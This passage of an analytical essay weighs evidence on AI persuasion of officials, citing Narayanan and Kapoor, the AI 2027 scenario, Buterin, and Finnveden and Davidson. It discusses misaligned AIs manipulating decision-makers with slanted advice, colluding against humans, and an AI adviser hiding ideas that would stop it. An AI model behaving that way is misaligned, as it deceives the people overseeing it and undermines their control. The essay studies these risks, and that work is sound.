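People who discover that someone is manipulating them usually become suspicious, warn each other and push back, whereas a software flaw stays until somebody fixes it. One British MP's office, for example, has stopped answering organised email campaigns.

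People have to notice that something is wrong before they can adapt. An office that receives thousands of similar emails can easily see this, but a slightly slanted summary gives the official reading it no clue. Adaptation therefore protects people better against crude, repeated methods than against a trusted adviser who misleads them only rarely. Competition could even push officials to rely more on the AI, if those who distrust it work more slowly.

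Sceptics also doubt that AI can improve much on the best human persuaders. Most famous politicians rose to power once, in one country, which suggests they happened to suit the moment. Salespeople seem to succeed more by finding the right customers and making many attempts than by being eloquent. Machines can far surpass people at chess because the rules are fixed and the result is clear, but politics is much less predictable, and the people involved respond to what a persuader does.

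Others answer that a few politicians, such as Lyndon Johnson, did have extraordinary talent. They add that a cult leader or salesman fails with most people, but a system that combined the strengths of all such persuaders might find an approach that works on nearly anyone. An AI could also wait for a crisis or support several promising politicians at once, which would make it depend less on luck.

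Both sides rely mostly on impressions of history, but the British experiments offer a limited test. AI's estimated effect was well above that of the best individual debater, so even the best humans had not reached the limit of persuasion in a short text conversation. But when the AI had to write at human speed and length, it only tied with coached debaters. This would be consistent with a limit on how persuasive anyone can be in a given number of words.

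If success depends mostly on finding the right audience and trying often, AI should be well suited to mass persuasion, where it can approach millions of people and concentrate on those who respond. A persuader facing a ten-member committee can choose which members to approach but can't switch to a more receptive committee. If outside events decide most votes, even a very skilled persuader will often lose.

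### Persuading people against their own interests

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

Their reason is that much of the error in these tasks is irreducible. Whether a person is persuaded depends partly on chance and on circumstances that no persuader can know, so trained humans may already be close to the best possible performance. They think AI far surpasses humans mainly where speed matters, as in chess, and that speed is irrelevant to most real-world tasks.

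Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that earlier tests of AI persuasion don't necessarily show whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. In some tests, participants only had to report whether they believed a claim, so they had nothing at stake. Others asked participants to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly.

*Import AI 462*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, describes Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments as definitive evidence that AI is more persuasive than humans. Clark (2026) has an interest in the subject, since Anthropic's Claude was among the models tested, but the description is fair for short text conversations with strangers. The experiments do not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, because participants give up nothing by agreeing with a policy proposal. The donation experiment comes closer to doing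 so, but participants gave away part of a £1 bonus, so the objection to the £20 test applies here too.

The results are harder to reconcile with what Narayanan and Kapoor say about speed, since AI's lead over coached debaters depended on how fast and how much it could write. They partly allow for this by listing limited patience as a minor human weakness and saying it is unclear how much allowance to make for it. If a team of humans with unlimited patience could match the AI, Narayanan and Kapoor could still claim to be right. But AI gives a persuader patience for free, which is one of its main advantages, so a forecast that leaves this out would be less useful.

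*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, claims that evidence is already proving the forecast wrong. It cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in one-on-one debates. But the opponents didn't have to act against their interests to change their minds, so the study does not test the forecast. The reply also mentions people who harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and a man who discussed with a chatbot his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These actions were plainly against the people's interests, but the cases can't show how much the chatbot contributed, or whether a human who talked with the same person for weeks would have had less influence.

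The reply has a better argument against irreducible error. Human methods for predicting protein structures had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Much of the error that had looked irreducible was due to the limits of the people working on the problem. But protein structures don't react to the person predicting them, so persuasion may have a lower ceiling.

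*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which created AI 2027, responds with a forecast about general ability. It predicts that AI will probably begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will be irrelevant. This doesn't show that persuasion has no limit. If the outcome of a conversation really is largely a matter of chance, a far more capable system would face the same limit.

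Narayanan and Kapoor could be right and AI 2027's committee could still fail, because its members think they are acting in their own interests. Agent-5 offers them military advantage, economic growth and good advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* likewise predicts that AIs will present their requests as good for a politician's constituents and re-election. The forecast would apply to such cases only if acting against your interests includes acting on a mistaken belief about what serves them, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't say whether it does.

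### Rival advisers

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks people will have AI to defend them. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives its leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He recommends countering persuasion with a less centralised flow of information and with AI systems that run on people's own devices and act in their interests. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from a slightly less capable system that analyses the persuader's claims. He gives an early example, a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours.

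Buterin concedes that giving everyone such protection within a few years would be very difficult. But if a small number of politicians, civil servants and company staff make the decisions that matter, equipping them first may be enough. He says many of the decision-makers he knows are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

A small group is thus easier to protect as well as to target. A government can give ten committee members a second AI adviser, train their staff to check it, and require an outside review before an important vote, but it can't do anything comparable for every voter. If governments take these steps, AI's advantage with officials could shrink much faster than its advantage with the public.

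In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, his comments on the essay, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that nobody in his scenario could build the second adviser. No rival to OpenBrain has an AI that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable. The Chinese company has raced just as hard and its AI is also misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the most advanced system. Even then, he doubts that any of them could make its AI trustworthy without falling further behind.

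Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI threatens human survival, offers a more immediate test in the same discussion. Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. He asks why, if defence normally keeps up with attack, nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of it. His example shows that a useful defence can arrive late. It is weaker evidence about officials, because governments have more reason to pay to protect them than anyone has to pay to protect scattered individuals.

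Much of the disagreement is about whether rival AIs would expose one another. Lukas Finnveden expects several misaligned systems to cooperate against humans and divide the gains. Tom Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't make a deal with humans and inform on the others. He thinks humans could make credible offers because they have courts and contracts, while even other AIs would have reason to distrust an AI that plans to break the law. Finnveden doubts that humans would offer enough. He also expects that once AIs pass some level of ability, people could no longer judge which one was telling the truth.

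That last worry applies even when the rivals are honest. An official who hears two capable systems contradict each other might investigate, but he might also follow the one he likes, or ignore the matter on the grounds that AIs often disagree. Systems from different companies may also share mistakes because their developers use similar methods and data. If two systems each have a 30% chance of missing a particular falsehood, both will miss it 9% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 30% of the time if they tend to make the same errors.

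There is little evidence on rival advisers, because the persuasion experiments with the public did not include one. The committee calculation suggests that an equally good opponent could cut a persuader's chance of success by more than half, but it assumes that the committee will listen to the opponent.

Davidson suggests a way to catch an AI adviser that hides useful ideas. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising ways to defend against dangerous AI, and separately ask human experts for 50 of their own. It would be a warning sign if the experts' list included an excellent idea that the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubts that this warning would lead to action. He says outside experts can already list things AI companies should be doing but aren't, and people disagree about whether this shows bad faith or a reasonable difference in priorities. An AI could neglect the projects most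 likely to stop it and benefit from the same disagreement.
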